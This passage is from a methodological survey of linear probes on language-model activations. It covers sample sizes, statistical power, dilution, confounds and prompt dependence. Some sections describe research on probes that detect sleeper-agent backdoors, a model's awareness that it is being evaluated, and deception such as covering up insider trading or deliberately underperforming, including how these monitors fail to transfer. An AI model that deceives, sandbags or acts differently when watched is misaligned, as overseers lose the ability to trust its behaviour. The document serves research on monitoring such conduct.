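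One experiment compared BERT, an early language model, with GloVe, which represents each word by the same 300 numbers in every context. The researchers fitted a logistic regression probe to each and compared the probes with McNemar's test, which uses only the texts that exactly one probe gets right. To estimate the test's power, they resampled the test texts many times and counted how often the difference was significant. On the tense task, 1,024 test texts gave too little power, and 4,096 gave at least 80%.

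A standard approximation gives a similar answer. McNemar's test has 80% power with about $7.85\,d/g^2$ test texts, where $g$ is the gap between the two probes' accuracies and $d$ is the fraction of texts that only one probe gets right. On the largest subset, BERT and GloVe were 3.2 percentage points apart. If $d$ was 15%, the test would need about 1,150 texts to reach that power. Larger gaps require far fewer texts: when Zhu and colleagues compared BERT with a copy they had briefly retrained on scrambled sentences, the gap was 9 to 15 points and 256 test texts were enough.

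They also proposed a recipe for planning the training set. The researcher runs a small pilot study and measures the gap $g$. If each probe's accuracy is within $g/2$ of the best that its type of probe can achieve, the ranking should hold. A textbook bound then gives the number of training texts that guarantees this:

$$n = \frac{8\,\ln(2|F|/\delta)}{g^2}$$

Here $|F|$ is the number of different probes the computer can represent, and $\delta$ is the chance that the guarantee fails, which they set to $10^{-8}$. For a logistic regression probe on BERT's 768 dimensions, their version is about $384/g^2$.

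Because the recipe squares the gap, small changes in the pilot result greatly change the recommended number of training texts. For BERT against GloVe, one pilot found a gap of 4.9 points, and the recipe recommended about 158,000 texts. Another found a gap of 0.9 points, and the recommendation rose to 4.6 million. Zhu and colleagues attribute the difference to some probes that did not train properly. Chance can also produce a gap in a small pilot. If two equally accurate probes disagree on 10% of texts, chance alone will produce an average gap of about 3.2 points on 64 test texts, close to the 3.4-point gap in Zhu and colleagues' smallest pilot.

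The recipe also contains a counting error. Each weight can take $2^{32}$ values, and Zhu and colleagues multiply this by the number of weights to get $|F|$. But the weights vary independently, so $|F|$ should be $2^{32}$ raised to the number of weights, which makes the recommendation about 350 times larger. Even the uncorrected figures are at least nine times the 16,384 training texts that came with the successful test set, so the bound is too loose for planning.

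These numbers don't apply to a researcher who only wants to know whether a concept is detectable. With just 20 test texts, a probe with a true accuracy of 80% has an 80% chance of passing the binomial test against guessing.

### Learning curves from 100 to 1,000 labels

Hazenoot and colleagues published a learning curve for their probes of financial sentences. They refitted each probe on five random subsets of the 1,000 training sentences and scored it on the same 500 test sentences. The accuracy formula can be tested against their results. If $z$ is the number for which $\Phi(z)$ equals the accuracy, the formula becomes

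$$\frac{1}{z^2} = \frac{4}{s^2} + \frac{16D}{s^4}\cdot\frac{1}{n}$$

so $1/z^2$ should fall on a straight line when plotted against $1/n$. Two points determine the line. The table averages the accuracies over four language models and gives the formula's forecasts for 500 and 1,000 labels, based only on the results at 100 and 250.

| Topic | 100 labels | 250 | 500 | 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental, measured | 91.1% | 92.8% | 93.7% | 94.4% |
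| Environmental, forecast | | | 93.3% | 93.6% |
| Social, measured | 86.5% | 88.4% | 89.2% | 90.2% |
| Social, forecast | | | 89.1% | 89.5% |
| Governance, measured | 81.3% | 84.0% | 85.3% | 86.8% |

The forecasts are always slightly low, by at most one percentage point. One possible reason is that the formula describes a difference-in-means probe, whereas the combined classifiers of Hazenoot and colleagues can learn to cancel correlated noise as they get more data.

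The table has no forecast for governance because the formula assumes classes of equal size. The published precision and recall imply that only about a quarter of the governance test sentences were positive, so a probe that always answered "no" would score about 75%. The 81% from 100 labels is therefore much less impressive than it looks. (The other two topics are also unbalanced, but less so, and the effect on the forecasts should be small.)

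The fitted lines imply separations of about 3.1 for environmental content and 2.6 for social content, with effective dimensions of roughly 80 and 55. Fitting the lines to only the first and last points gives effective dimensions of about 120 and 75. These values describe a complicated probe, so they are only rough guides to the noise in the activations, but the effective dimensions are all far below the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B. If all 4,096 were equally noisy, a probe trained on 100 labels would reach only 64% accuracy for a concept with a separation of 3.1, but the environmental probe reached 89.5%.

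The probes also depended on labelled data that the label counts don't include. For each model and topic, Hazenoot and colleagues used another 500 labelled sentences to choose how to pool the tokens, and chose the prompt around each sentence partly by cross-validation on all 2,000.

On governance sentences, the accuracy of last-token probes varied by 3 to 5 points across seven prompts, and prompts that defined the topic generally did better than the bare sentence. Going from 100 to 1,000 labels raised governance accuracy by 5.5 points on average, so a researcher with few labels may gain nearly as much from a better prompt as from several hundred more labels. However, the prompt usually defined the topic and asked the model about it, so by the last token the model may already have been computing an answer. The probe may then be detecting that answer instead of something the model computes about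 every text.

Asking the model a yes-or-no question requires no labels. With 100 labels, the probe was at least as accurate as the model's answer in eight of the twelve combinations of model and topic, and with 250 labels it was at least as accurate in eleven.

### How quickly the direction settles

A probe can classify well even when its direction still changes from one training sample to the next. *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (Wenkmann and Garreau, 2025) measured this variation for concept activation vectors, which are directions fitted to separate examples of a concept from random examples. Researchers first used these vectors mainly to explain image classifiers.

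Researchers in one study drew 50 random sets of $N$ examples, for each of several values of $N$ between 10 and 300, and fitted a concept vector using each set. They then added up the variances of the vector's coordinates across the 50 fits. This total fell roughly in proportion to $1/N$ for images, tables, text, and images paired with text. The text experiments used a BERT sentiment classifier and SmolLM2, a language model with 1.7 billion parameters. The researchers also proved that logistic regression and several other methods follow this rule when $N$ is large.

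The rule covers only part of the error, because they kept the concept examples fixed while they varied the random ones. For a difference-in-means direction with $n_+$ concept examples and $N$ random ones, the error variance in each dimension is $1/n_+ + 1/N$ (in units of the within-class variance). This is the same as for a balanced dataset of size

$$n_{\text{balanced}} = \frac{4\,n_+ N}{n_+ + N}$$

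With 50 concept examples, which Wenkmann and Garreau give as the average for a popular image dataset, adding 50 random examples makes a balanced set of 100. Adding 500 random examples instead is equivalent to having a balanced set of 182, and no number of random examples can raise this above 200. Going from 50 to 500 random examples cuts the variance they measured by 90%, but cuts the total error variance by only 45%. The measured variance falls more because the vectors all share the same 50 concept examples, so it leaves out the error caused by anything unusual about those examples.

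Conclusions drawn from a direction can vary even when the direction itself is stable. Researchers often use the direction to compute a score, which is the fraction of a class's examples for which a small shift along the direction would strengthen the model's prediction of that class. Wenkmann and Garreau found that the score's variance often stopped falling as $N$ grew. They attribute this to examples very close to the borderline, for which a tiny change in the vector switches the result from positive to negative. They recommend splitting the random examples into several sets and averaging the scores, which reduces this variance in proportion to the number of sets. Averaging doesn't remove error from the concept examples, because all the sets share them.

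For matched pairs, how quickly the direction settles depends on how well the pairs agree. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* studied 36 datasets about the behaviour and personality of AI assistants, using Llama-2-7B-Chat. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change its output. Each vector in this study was the difference between the two activations in a pair, averaged over the pairs. Steering was more reliable on datasets where these differences pointed in similar directions, and on those where the two classes were well separated along the vector.

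The number of pairs needed can be estimated from the same kind of agreement. Suppose the differences from two separate pairs have an average cosine of $c$. If each difference is the true direction plus independent noise, the average of $m$ differences has a cosine with the true direction of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{1 + \dfrac{1-c}{c\,m}}}$$

To reach a cosine of 0.9, a researcher needs about 5 pairs if $c$ is 0.5, about 38 if it is 0.1 and about 420 if it is 0.01. A pilot study with a few dozen pairs is enough for a rough estimate of $c$ unless $c$ is very small. The researcher should compare the pairs' differences with each other rather than with their average, because each difference is part of the average and this raises its cosine with it. Even with 25 pairs of pure noise, each difference would have a cosine of about 0.2 with the average.

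A direction that has stopped changing as examples are added may not be the only one that works. The thesis compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. They produced clearly different vectors for the same behaviour, but these steered the model about equally well. Adding more pairs of one prompt type makes the estimate for that type more precise, but may never bring the estimate closer to the direction that another type would give.

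### Which probe to use when texts are scarce

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, ran the broadest comparison of probes on small datasets. They collected 113 classification tasks, from identifying front-page headlines to judging whether one sentence follows from another, and varied the number of training texts from 2 to 1,024. They ran most experiments on Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main ones on Llama-3.1-8B.

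Kantamneni and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help with probing. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that rewrites each activation as a combination of a few features from a set, which in this study contained between 16,000 and a million. Researchers hope that each feature corresponds to one concept. To build a sparse-feature probe, they picked the 16 or 128 features whose average values differed most between the two classes and fitted a logistic regression to those alone.

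In theory, this could greatly reduce the number of texts needed. Suppose one of 16,000 features has a separation of 1 for the concept, and the others are unrelated Gaussian noise with the same spread. With $n$ balanced texts, the largest difference among the noise features is typically about $8.2/\sqrt{n}$. This falls to 1 at about 67 texts, where the right feature has an even chance of exceeding it. If it is chosen, the probe would be right 69% of the time. In the earlier equal-noise calculation, a difference-in-means probe needed about 5,700 texts to reach 60%.

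Kantamneni and colleagues imitated a practitioner who tries several methods and keeps the one with the best validation AUC. They did this once with only ordinary methods, such as penalised logistic regression and small neural networks, and once with sparse-feature probes added. On average, adding the sparse-feature probes did not meaningfully improve the test AUC at any training size.

One likely reason is that the concepts were spread over many features. On almost every task, the sparse-feature probe kept improving as it used more features, usually smoothly. The effective dimensions from the financial sentences suggest that ordinary probes may also have had less noise to overcome than in the equal-noise calculation.

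At the smallest sizes, the practitioner also had little basis for choosing a method. With up to 3 texts, Kantamneni and colleagues had to select settings by training AUC, which is almost uninformative in thousands of dimensions. With 4 to 12 texts they held out two at a time, and with 13 to 128 they used six-fold cross-validation. Most methods had a perfect validation AUC on the smallest datasets, so the choice depended on a tie-breaking rule. With only a dozen texts, fixing the type of probe and its penalty in advance is more sensible.

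The study also tested two other common problems with small datasets:

- **Unequal classes.** The share of positive texts ranged from 5% to 95%. Sparse-feature probes again gave no average benefit. The balanced-size formula shows why rare concepts are hard: 100 texts with only 5 positives are worth about 19 balanced ones to a difference-in-means probe.
- **Wrong labels.** They flipped up to half of the training labels at random and tested on clean ones. Ordinary logistic regression did better on average than a sparse-feature probe with 128 features.

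Sparse features had one advantage with labels that were wrong for other reasons. In a dataset of grammatical and ungrammatical sentences, the majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels checked. On those sentences, a probe using a single feature matched the majority vote more often than logistic regression did, although the two were about equally accurate overall. A probe with one feature has little capacity to fit the annotators' habits. But Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary logistic regression could also help identify the mislabelled sentences.

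They did not test difference-in-means, so the evidence for using it on small datasets comes from other work, such as Said and colleagues' finding that its directions are more repeatable. On tabular data, Wenkmann and Garreau found that difference-in-means gave the most stable vectors for a given amount of computing time, but they did not compare the methods' performance on later tasks. Logistic regression with a heavy penalty behaves much like difference-in-means, so the two should differ most when the penalty is light.

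Difference-in-means is therefore a reasonable default for a few dozen texts, especially if the researcher cares about the direction itself. It has no penalty to tune, and its errors are easy to calculate. Penalised logistic regression is better once there are enough texts to select the penalty reliably, or when a few very noisy coordinates would dominate a plain average. It was most often the best of the ordinary methods in Kantamneni and colleagues' tests with up to 1,024 balanced training texts.

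### When a handful of examples is enough

Some probes work with little data. Galeone and colleagues perfectly separated questions about real things from questions about invented ones, using 50 of each. Kantamneni and colleagues cite 2024 work by MacDiarmid and colleagues that used probes to catch synthetic sleeper agents, which are models that researchers deliberately trained to misbehave under certain conditions. A behaviour trained into a model on purpose, with a clear trigger, could well be easier to detect than one that arose by accident.

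The formula explains why such small datasets can be enough. The table gives the expected AUC of a difference-in-means probe when the effective dimension is 100, which is within the range that the financial sentences suggested.

| Separation $s$ | 2 texts | 10 texts | 100 texts | 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.997 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
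| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.59 |

A separation of 8 is at the low end of what Hai and Li measured for explicit demographic words. At that separation, one example of each class is enough for a nearly perfect ranking, because the two texts differ so much along the concept direction that noise in the other directions hardly matters. Five new texts are enough to check the result, since a probe that classifies all five correctly passes the binomial test.

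Matched pairs can make weaker concepts look almost as easy to detect. At the within-pair correlation of 0.9 used earlier, 5 pairs are as informative as 100 unpaired texts, and the expected AUC for a separation of 3 rises from 0.82 to 0.96. Much of the success of contrast pairs may come from cancelling the variation that the two texts in a pair share, so a researcher who has only unpaired texts shouldn't expect the same result from the same number of texts.

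A weak concept can need many more examples. With a separation of 0.5, a probe trained on the running example's 100 texts would have an AUC of about 0.53 and would pass the AUC test on 100 new texts only about 15% of the time. By the rule that halving the separation requires sixteen times as many examples, a concept half as strong as one that needed 25 pairs could need 400 pairs.

Published successes also give a biased picture of how many examples are needed, because researchers are more likely to write up a probe trained on 20 texts if it worked. Some of these probes may have worked for reasons that have little to do with the concept. In a dataset of texts by humans and by ChatGPT, Kantamneni and colleagues found that a single feature that responded mainly to punctuation separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.82. The ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop, and the human ones with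 a space. Differences like this are often the strongest signal in a dataset, so a probe trained on a handful of examples will learn them first.

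## Experiments that vary which texts are used

Researchers have to change the texts to find out whether a probe depends on something peculiar to them, because collecting more texts of the same kind can't show this. They have mixed informative sentences with neutral ones, compared benchmarks with different formats, reworded the prompt around an unchanged task, and tested probes in situations unlike the ones used for training.

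### Mixing in neutral sentences

Hai and Li studied the effect of purity on real models. They made 340 contexts by combining 44 professions, 20 personal traits and 20 activities with several sentence frames. For each of four attributes (gender, race, religion and age), they wrote two sentences per context using contrasting explicit words, such as "man" and "woman" or "Christian" and "Muslim". They also wrote 680 neutral sentences in the same contexts, using words such as "person", and labelled these at random.

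The six models were BERT-base, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and four sizes of GPT-2. Hai and Li averaged each sentence's middle-layer activations over all tokens and fitted a penalised logistic regression to the averages. Keeping each context in a single fold mattered little here, since splitting the sentences at random raised the AUC by at most 0.011.

When every sentence contained a marker word, the AUC was 1.000 in all 24 combinations of model and attribute. In datasets of 300 sentences with a purity of 0.3 (90 marked and 210 neutral), the AUC was between 0.67 and 0.73. The purity formula gives a maximum of 0.755 at this purity, so dilution by neutral sentences explains most of the drop.

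Hai and Li attribute the remaining shortfall (0.03 to 0.08) to the difficulty of learning the direction from a few hundred texts. Their data support this explanation. The ceiling was nearly the same for all 24 combinations, but combinations with a larger separation tended to have a higher AUC (rank correlation 0.85), as expected if a stronger concept is easier to learn.

Hai and Li repeated the comparison at nine purities. The formula's average error was 0.015 in the median combination and 0.048 in the worst. This is good evidence about dilution, but it hardly tests how the AUC depends on separation, because all the measured separations were above 8 and the formula gives almost the same curve for any separation above about 6.6. When they instead fitted the separation to each curve, they got values between about 3 and 8 in 22 of the 24 combinations.

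More flexible probes did not recover the lost accuracy. Across 72 combinations of model, attribute and purity, the AUC was typically 0.015 lower for a small neural network than for the linear probe, and 0.068 lower for a kernel classifier. The neural network was noticeably better in four combinations, three of them on BERT. With 300 texts, the extra flexibility mostly let the probes fit noise.

### The lowest detectable purity

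Suppose a probe already has the best direction and the marked texts are perfectly separable. At low purity, its AUC exceeds 0.5 by roughly the purity. With 300 test texts, the AUC must exceed about 0.555 to pass at the 5% level, so the purity must be about 0.05 to 0.06, or roughly 17 marked texts out of 300. With the running example's 100 test texts, the purity must be about 0.10.

At that purity, the test succeeds only half the time. Reaching 80% power with 300 texts requires a purity of nearly 0.09, and an even higher one after correcting for cross-validation.

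A real probe also has to learn its direction from the diluted texts. In synthetic data with a known separation, Hai and Li found that learned probes needed 2 to 2.5 times the ideal purity to detect the concept half the time. The factor is probably smaller for explicit words in language models, because the large separations of these words make the direction easier to learn.

### Why the training gap barely closes

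Hai and Li also measured the gap between training and test AUC as they added texts at a purity of 0.3. Their theoretical bound on the gap between training and test error shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 29% with each doubling of the dataset. The measured AUC gap shrank roughly like $n^{-0.09}$, or about 6% per doubling.

This happened because the probe kept fitting its training texts almost perfectly, including the neutral sentences with random labels. Its training AUC stayed close to 1, but its test AUC could not exceed 0.755. As long as the probe can memorise the training labels, the gap between the two AUCs can't fall below about 0.245, however well the probe learns the concept. By Cover's theorem, a probe with 768 dimensions can usually fit random labels for up to about 1,500 texts.

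The bound assumes a fixed limit on the size of the probe's weights, but the fitted probe used larger weights when there were fewer texts. When Hai and Li made the penalty on large weights 100 times heavier, the gap shrank faster, roughly as $n^{-0.29}$ to $n^{-0.37}$. A large gap that shrinks slowly is therefore poor evidence that more texts would improve the test score. At low purity, much of the gap may come from the probe memorising labels on texts that contain no evidence.

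### How far these results apply

All the marked sentences contained an explicit word for the attribute, so a probe could succeed by detecting that word. In the two models where Hai and Li examined every layer, the best layer for mixed texts was the first or second in five of eight combinations. This would be expected of a word detector, because early layers carry a lot of information about which words are present.

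To move away from templates, Hai and Li had a language model paraphrase the marked sentences. They tested three of the six models on 208 pairs. The separation fell in all 12 combinations, to between about a quarter and three-fifths of its value on templates. The lowest value was 2.8, for gender in Qwen2.5-7B, compared with 8.3 on templates. A separation of 2.8 would lower the ceiling at a purity of 0.3 to about 0.69.

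Some of that fall may be due to shrinkage in the estimate, because there were fewer pairs. A filter also kept paraphrased pairs only if both sentences still contained their marker words. It would have removed a paraphrase that conveyed gender without such a word, so the experiment tests the effect of rewording the rest of the sentence, not of expressing the concept implicitly.

The neutral sentences were not completely neutral either. When Hai and Li applied the gender probe to 160 neutral sentences about 16 occupations, it separated stereotypically male from stereotypically female occupations with an AUC of 0.69 to 0.87, depending on the model. This did not affect the main experiment because the neutral sentences were labeled at random, and probes trained to predict those labels never beat chance in 72 tests.

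The reported $p$-values are tiny, but the 160 sentences cover only 16 occupations, so they are not independent tests. If each occupation counts once, the AUC has a standard deviation of 0.15 under chance, which puts the results 1.3 to 2.5 standard deviations above 0.5. The evidence for the lower AUCs is therefore weak, although the effect had the same direction in all six models.

Such leakage would matter in a real corpus, where the labels of neutral texts aren't random. Hai and Li simulated this by giving neutral sentences the stereotypical label 75% of the time. As purity approached zero, the AUC levelled off at 0.64 to 0.69 instead of falling to 0.5. In such a corpus, counting only the texts with explicit markers would underestimate how much evidence the dataset contains.

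Five of the six models date from 2018 or 2019, and the largest has about 7 billion parameters. The bigger limitation is that none of the concepts was both abstract and weak. For a concept with a separation of 1 at a purity of 0.3, a difference-in-means probe trained on 300 texts in 768 equally noisy dimensions would have an expected AUC of about 0.51. The perfect scores on words like "man" and "woman" therefore don't show that a subtle concept would be detectable in a dataset of the same size.

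### When the label matches the source of the text

Dilution lowers a score, but a confound, which is a feature other than the concept that differs between the classes, can raise it. Researchers testing whether a model represents different kinds of reasoning often take each kind from a different benchmark, which creates an obvious confound because the benchmark changes along with the kind of reasoning. *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode* (Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, 2026) examined this design.

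One experiment used 250 questions from each of three benchmarks. The deductive questions, in which the answer follows from stated rules, came from LogiQA 2.0. The questions labelled as inductive were science questions from ARC-Challenge, and those labelled as abductive, which ask for the best explanation of two observations, came from αNLI. A probe on layer 32 of Qwen3-14B predicted the reasoning label with 100% cross-validated accuracy, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

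Sahoo and colleagues then applied four controls:

| Control | Accuracy | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Predict the benchmark instead of the reasoning type | 100% | 33.3% |
| Predict the reasoning type from the number of answer options alone | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| Use only the two benchmarks with four options (500 questions) | Near-perfect | 50% |
| Remove benchmark, option count and response length from the activations | About 33.5% | 33.3% |

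The benchmark and reasoning-type labels are identical in this dataset, so predicting either one had to give the same result. Results from this dataset therefore can't show which of the two the probe detected.

The option-count classifier scored 33.3%, which equals chance. It should have scored about 67%, because the αNLI questions have two options and the others have four, so a classifier that knows the number of options can identify all 250 αNLI questions and guess between the other two benchmarks. The classifier therefore probably did not work as intended, although Sahoo and colleagues interpret its accuracy as evidence that option count partly separates the classes.

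Restricting the data to four-option questions removed a third of the sample and one of the three classes. The probe was still almost perfect with the remaining 500 questions. The number of options no longer varied, so it can't explain this result. LogiQA questions come with a passage of text and ARC questions are about science, so differences in topic, length and vocabulary could still explain it.

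The fourth control is the basis for the claim that the separation came entirely from format. Sahoo and colleagues used regression to predict each activation from three features, including which benchmark the question came from, and kept the part that the regression did not explain. But the benchmark is the reasoning label under another name. Apart from a small effect of the regression's penalty, the procedure subtracts from each activation the mean of its own class:

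$$r_i = h_i - \bar h_{\text{class}(i)}$$

All three classes then have a mean of zero, so a logistic regression fitted to the whole dataset gives every activation a weight of zero, and the probe performs at chance. This would happen even if the model represented deductive reasoning perfectly. Applying the same procedure to true and false statements would remove any truth direction and appear to show that a truth probe detects only format.

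The control kept the sample at 750 questions but removed all linear information about the label, real or spurious, so the fall from 100% to 33.5% is not evidence against a reasoning direction. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that the control may have removed genuine signal, and suggest removing only option count and response length. Removing even response length is risky, because a model that reasons differently may also write longer or shorter answers.

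Two other experiments in the paper give limited support to its conclusion. In one, Sahoo and colleagues compared the model's written reasoning with descriptions of the three types, and the best-matching description was the one for the intended type 42.5% of the time. This is about five standard errors above chance, but the effect is small, and the comparison depends on how well the descriptions were written.

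They also pushed the activations along the direction from one class to another while the model answered at most 15 questions that it had previously got wrong. The model then got 40.0% right. Pushing along 20 random directions gave an average of 31.7%, and five of those directions did at least as well as the class direction. With so few questions, the difference is little more than one answer, so the test had little chance of detecting a moderate effect.

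The study shows that a probe's perfect accuracy on three benchmarks is no evidence of three kinds of reasoning. To find out whether a reasoning direction exists, researchers would need to test several kinds of reasoning within one format, or use several benchmarks for each kind, hold out whole benchmarks, and check whether the probe still works on them.

Confounds also reduce detection accuracy when they only partly match the label. Hai and Li selected training sentences so that the gender label was correlated with whether the sentence described a profession or a trait, then tested on balanced sentences. At a correlation of 0.8, the AUC fell from 0.699 to 0.615. They drew only one sample at each correlation and the intermediate results were erratic, so the experiment supports an overall drop in AUC but doesn't establish how the drop varies with the correlation.

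### Matching the texts by template

Abdelwahab and colleagues tried to prevent confounding when they wrote their texts. They drew their templates from 30,000 short passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of free e-books. To add variety, they changed the setting after every five examples, from workplaces to sport, politics or social media. The datasets ranged from 8,296 texts for investigation to 15,350 for envy, and they used 70% of each for training.

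A probe for ambition on the last token's activation in Llama-3-8B, which has 4,096 dimensions like the running example, reached 91% accuracy at layer 15 and 92% at layer 32. The researchers also compressed the activations to their principal components, the axes along which activations vary most. They computed these axes from the original book passages, without using the concept labels. The layer-32 probe still reached 84% with 40 components and 88% with 80. Most of the signal lies in a few dozen high-variance dimensions, which is encouraging for small studies.

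But templates did not make the two classes use the same words. Abdelwahab and colleagues averaged the token vectors that enter the model's first layer, and a probe on that average was 87% accurate. These vectors don't depend on context or word order, so the probe could use only which words occurred. Some of those words express the concept, such as "aim" and "excel" for ambition. Others may reflect habits of the language model that wrote the examples, and the accuracy doesn't show how much each kind contributed.

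The same researchers also tested the probes on longer texts. They generated 50 stories per concept, each with 32 sentences, and included the concept only in the two sentences that linked the story's three paragraphs. The score of the last-token probe for ambition, averaged over the stories, was above its threshold in those two sentences and below it elsewhere. A probe on the running average of all activations so far did not show this pattern.

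This is dilution within a single text. By the end of the first linking sentence, the average covers eleven sentences, ten of which have nothing to do with ambition. If the sentences are equally long, the concept shifts the average by only one eleventh as much as it shifts the linking sentence's own activations. Mean pooling that works well on single sentences may therefore fail on whole pages, even when every page is labeled correctly.

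### Changing the prompt around the same task

Researchers derive many directions from contrasting prompts rather than contrasting passages. For example, to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested, they compare its activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with those on prompts that describe ordinary use. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, tested how much the wording of those prompts matters.

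He wrote six descriptions of an evaluation and six of ordinary use. One of the evaluation descriptions was of a trial monitored by an oversight team, and the ordinary settings included a private chat and an app's automated requests. Pairing each evaluation description with each ordinary one gave 36 contrasts, or wrappers, which he placed around the same tasks. He computed a difference-in-means direction for each wrapper.

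Noël built two directions with the same wrapper and separate halves of the tasks, and their cosine was 0.9995. Directions built with different wrappers had an average cosine of 0.37. One task was enough to recover a wrapper's direction with a cosine of 0.99, because the matched design leaves little besides the difference between the two descriptions. A dataset with hundreds of tasks and one wrapper therefore contains, in effect, one example of the contrast.

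That stability depends on how a dataset is built. In another group's dataset, whose items varied in wording, Noël found that one item gave a direction with a cosine of only 0.14 to the direction from the full dataset. Researchers who check only whether halves of their data agree could conclude that a direction is very reliable when the halves agree because the dataset is very uniform.

The wrapper also determined whether scores rose or fell with model size. Noël scored the directions on 400 separate prompts and correlated the scores with size across four Qwen2.5 models, from 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The correlation ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. Two published studies had reported opposite trends, and both results fell within this range.

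Correlations across four models are very unstable, and if the scores were pure noise, every value from −1 to +1 would be equally likely. The range alone therefore proves little, so Noël split the 400 scoring prompts in half and recalculated each wrapper's trend. The trends from the two halves had a correlation of 0.78, which is good evidence that they depend on the wrapper and not just on the choice of scoring prompts. He also found trends in both directions across six Qwen3 models and across four OLMo-2 models.

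Adding tasks would hardly help a study that compares models. Noël estimated how consistently the scores ranked the four Qwen2.5 models, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.80 is a conventional target. With one wrapper, the estimate was 0.018. Unlimited tasks would raise it to 0.021, and unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541. He estimated that nine wrappers could reach 0.80 if the models differed as much as published scores suggest.

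The same data suggest dividing a fixed number of texts among several wrappers rather than using only one. About 27% of the variation in the directions was common to all the wrappers. If the rest is independent between wrappers that share neither description, a direction from one wrapper has a cosine of about 0.52 with the common direction, and the average over ten such wrappers has a cosine of about 0.89.

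The running example's 100 training texts could be 50 tasks in one pair of prompts, or five tasks in each of ten pairs. The second design is much better if the aim is to find what the prompts have in common. (Even that may be only a tendency to mention tests or graders.)

Noël's results don't show that models fail to represent being tested. His 400 scoring prompts were also heavily confounded. The "testing" prompts were synthetic multiple-choice questions and the others were real user requests, so word counts alone could separate the two classes almost perfectly. His strongest evidence is therefore the comparison between directions, which doesn't use these prompts.

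### Testing deception probes in new situations

A researcher who wants to monitor a model can't choose the situations in which it will be deceptive. Yoo and Skapars (2026), in *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, trained a probe on one kind of deception and tested it on three others. ("OOD" means "out of distribution", or unlike the training data.) The training texts were responses from simple role-playing scenarios in which the model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, could lie. The researchers averaged its layer-15 activations over each response.

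GPT-4o labelled the responses as honest, deceptive or ambiguous, and Yoo and Skapars discarded the ambiguous ones. This removed 140 of the 371 responses in the training set and left 59 honest and 172 deceptive ones, which give a difference-in-means probe about the same precision as 176 texts split evenly between the two classes. The same rule removed between 19% and 46% of the responses in the test sets. The AUCs below were therefore measured on fairly clear cases and would probably be lower for a monitor that had to score every response.

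| Test situation | Texts after filtering | AUC, trained on role-playing | AUC, trained on the same situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting a trade based on inside information | 255 | 0.706 | 0.936 |
| Confirming whether it used inside information | 122 | 0.874 | 0.950 |
| Deliberately underperforming on some tasks | 621 | 0.606 | 0.869 |

The last column shows results for probes trained and tested within each situation by five-fold cross-validation, using only the 100 largest principal components of the role-playing activations. In the second situation, each of these probes had about 98 training texts but did better than the probe trained on 231 role-playing texts. The activations contained the information needed for the new situations, but the role-playing probe weighted it incorrectly.

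Yoo and Skapars then looked for a subset of those components that would transfer better. They added components one at a time, choosing whichever most improved the AUC on labelled texts from the new situation. They always fitted the probe's weights to role-playing texts. The AUC rose from 0.71 to 0.93 for reporting trades, with about 15 components, and from 0.61 to 0.83 for underperformance, with 14.

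Using fewer dimensions can't be the whole explanation, because using the same number of highest-variance components did much worse in these two situations. The search needed labels from the new situation, so it shows what is possible but isn't a method ready to use on an unknown situation.

They also had a language model read examples from each component and judge whether the difference looked general or superficial. A probe on the 19 components it rated highest had an AUC of 0.88 for reporting trades and 0.66 for underperformance. This method needed no texts from the new situations, but the improvement for underperformance was small. The researchers did not check whether the components match their descriptions.

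These results come from one model and one training set, and there are at least two possible explanations for the poor transfer. The role-playing probe may have learned superficial features, such as explicit denials. Alternatively, lying in a role-play and deliberately failing a task may be different behaviours that share a label. The study can't distinguish between these explanations because the situations differ in topic, instructions and type of deception.

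### Telling dilution, confounding and wording apart

Each problem responds differently to a controlled change in the texts, and only dilution improves with more texts of the same kind.

| Problem | Change that reveals it | Effect of more texts of the same kind |
|---|---|---|
| Dilution | Vary the share of neutral texts while keeping the contexts the same | A weak signal becomes detectable, but the AUC stays below the limit set by purity |
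| Confounding | Make the suspected feature equally common in both classes | The false result becomes more convincing |
| Dependence on wording | Keep the tasks the same and hold out whole prompts or templates | The direction becomes more precise for the original wording only |

Suppose a probe for annoyance has an AUC of 0.70 on customer complaints. If the AUC rises to 0.95 on complaints that independent readers judge to contain clear evidence of annoyance or calm, dilution is a likely explanation for the lower score, though choosing clear cases can also raise the AUC for a concept that comes in degrees. If the AUC falls to 0.5 when annoyed and calm complaints have the same length, the probe was probably detecting length. If the probe works on complaints written from one set of templates but fails when the same complaints are reworded, the researchers need to add templates rather than write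 more complaints from the existing ones.

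## Comparisons with control labels, untrained networks and simple text features

A probe that labels new texts better than chance has detected some difference between the classes, but a program that only counts words might detect it too. To learn whether the probe's score is evidence about the language model, researchers need to compare it with scores obtained without the model or with an untrained version of it.

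### Why 50% is a low bar

A linear probe can detect many angry texts from the activations of a language model with random weights, although the model does not represent anger in any interesting sense. The model still assigns each word its own vector, so the probe can identify these texts by detecting a word such as "furious". For example, assume the vectors are random, with length 1 and 4,096 dimensions, and a researcher averages them over a text of 50 different words. Two of these vectors typically have a cosine of only 1/64. If one of the words is "furious", it moves the average by 1/50 along its own vector, while the other 49 words together typically move it only about a ninth as far in that direction, so the probe can detect the word easily.

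The same argument applies to topics, because texts on one topic share words. Some architectures also add a vector for each position in the text, so the last token's activation contains information about the text's length.

The possible comparisons answer different questions.

| Comparison | Question |
|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | Are the activations related to the labels at all? |
| Text length or word counts | Could a simple classifier do as well from the text alone? |
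| The model's input word vectors, averaged | Does processing the words in context help? |
| Control labels | How well can this probe learn an arbitrary rule about words or topics? |
| The same network with random weights | Did training make the concept easier to read? |

### Word counts and length

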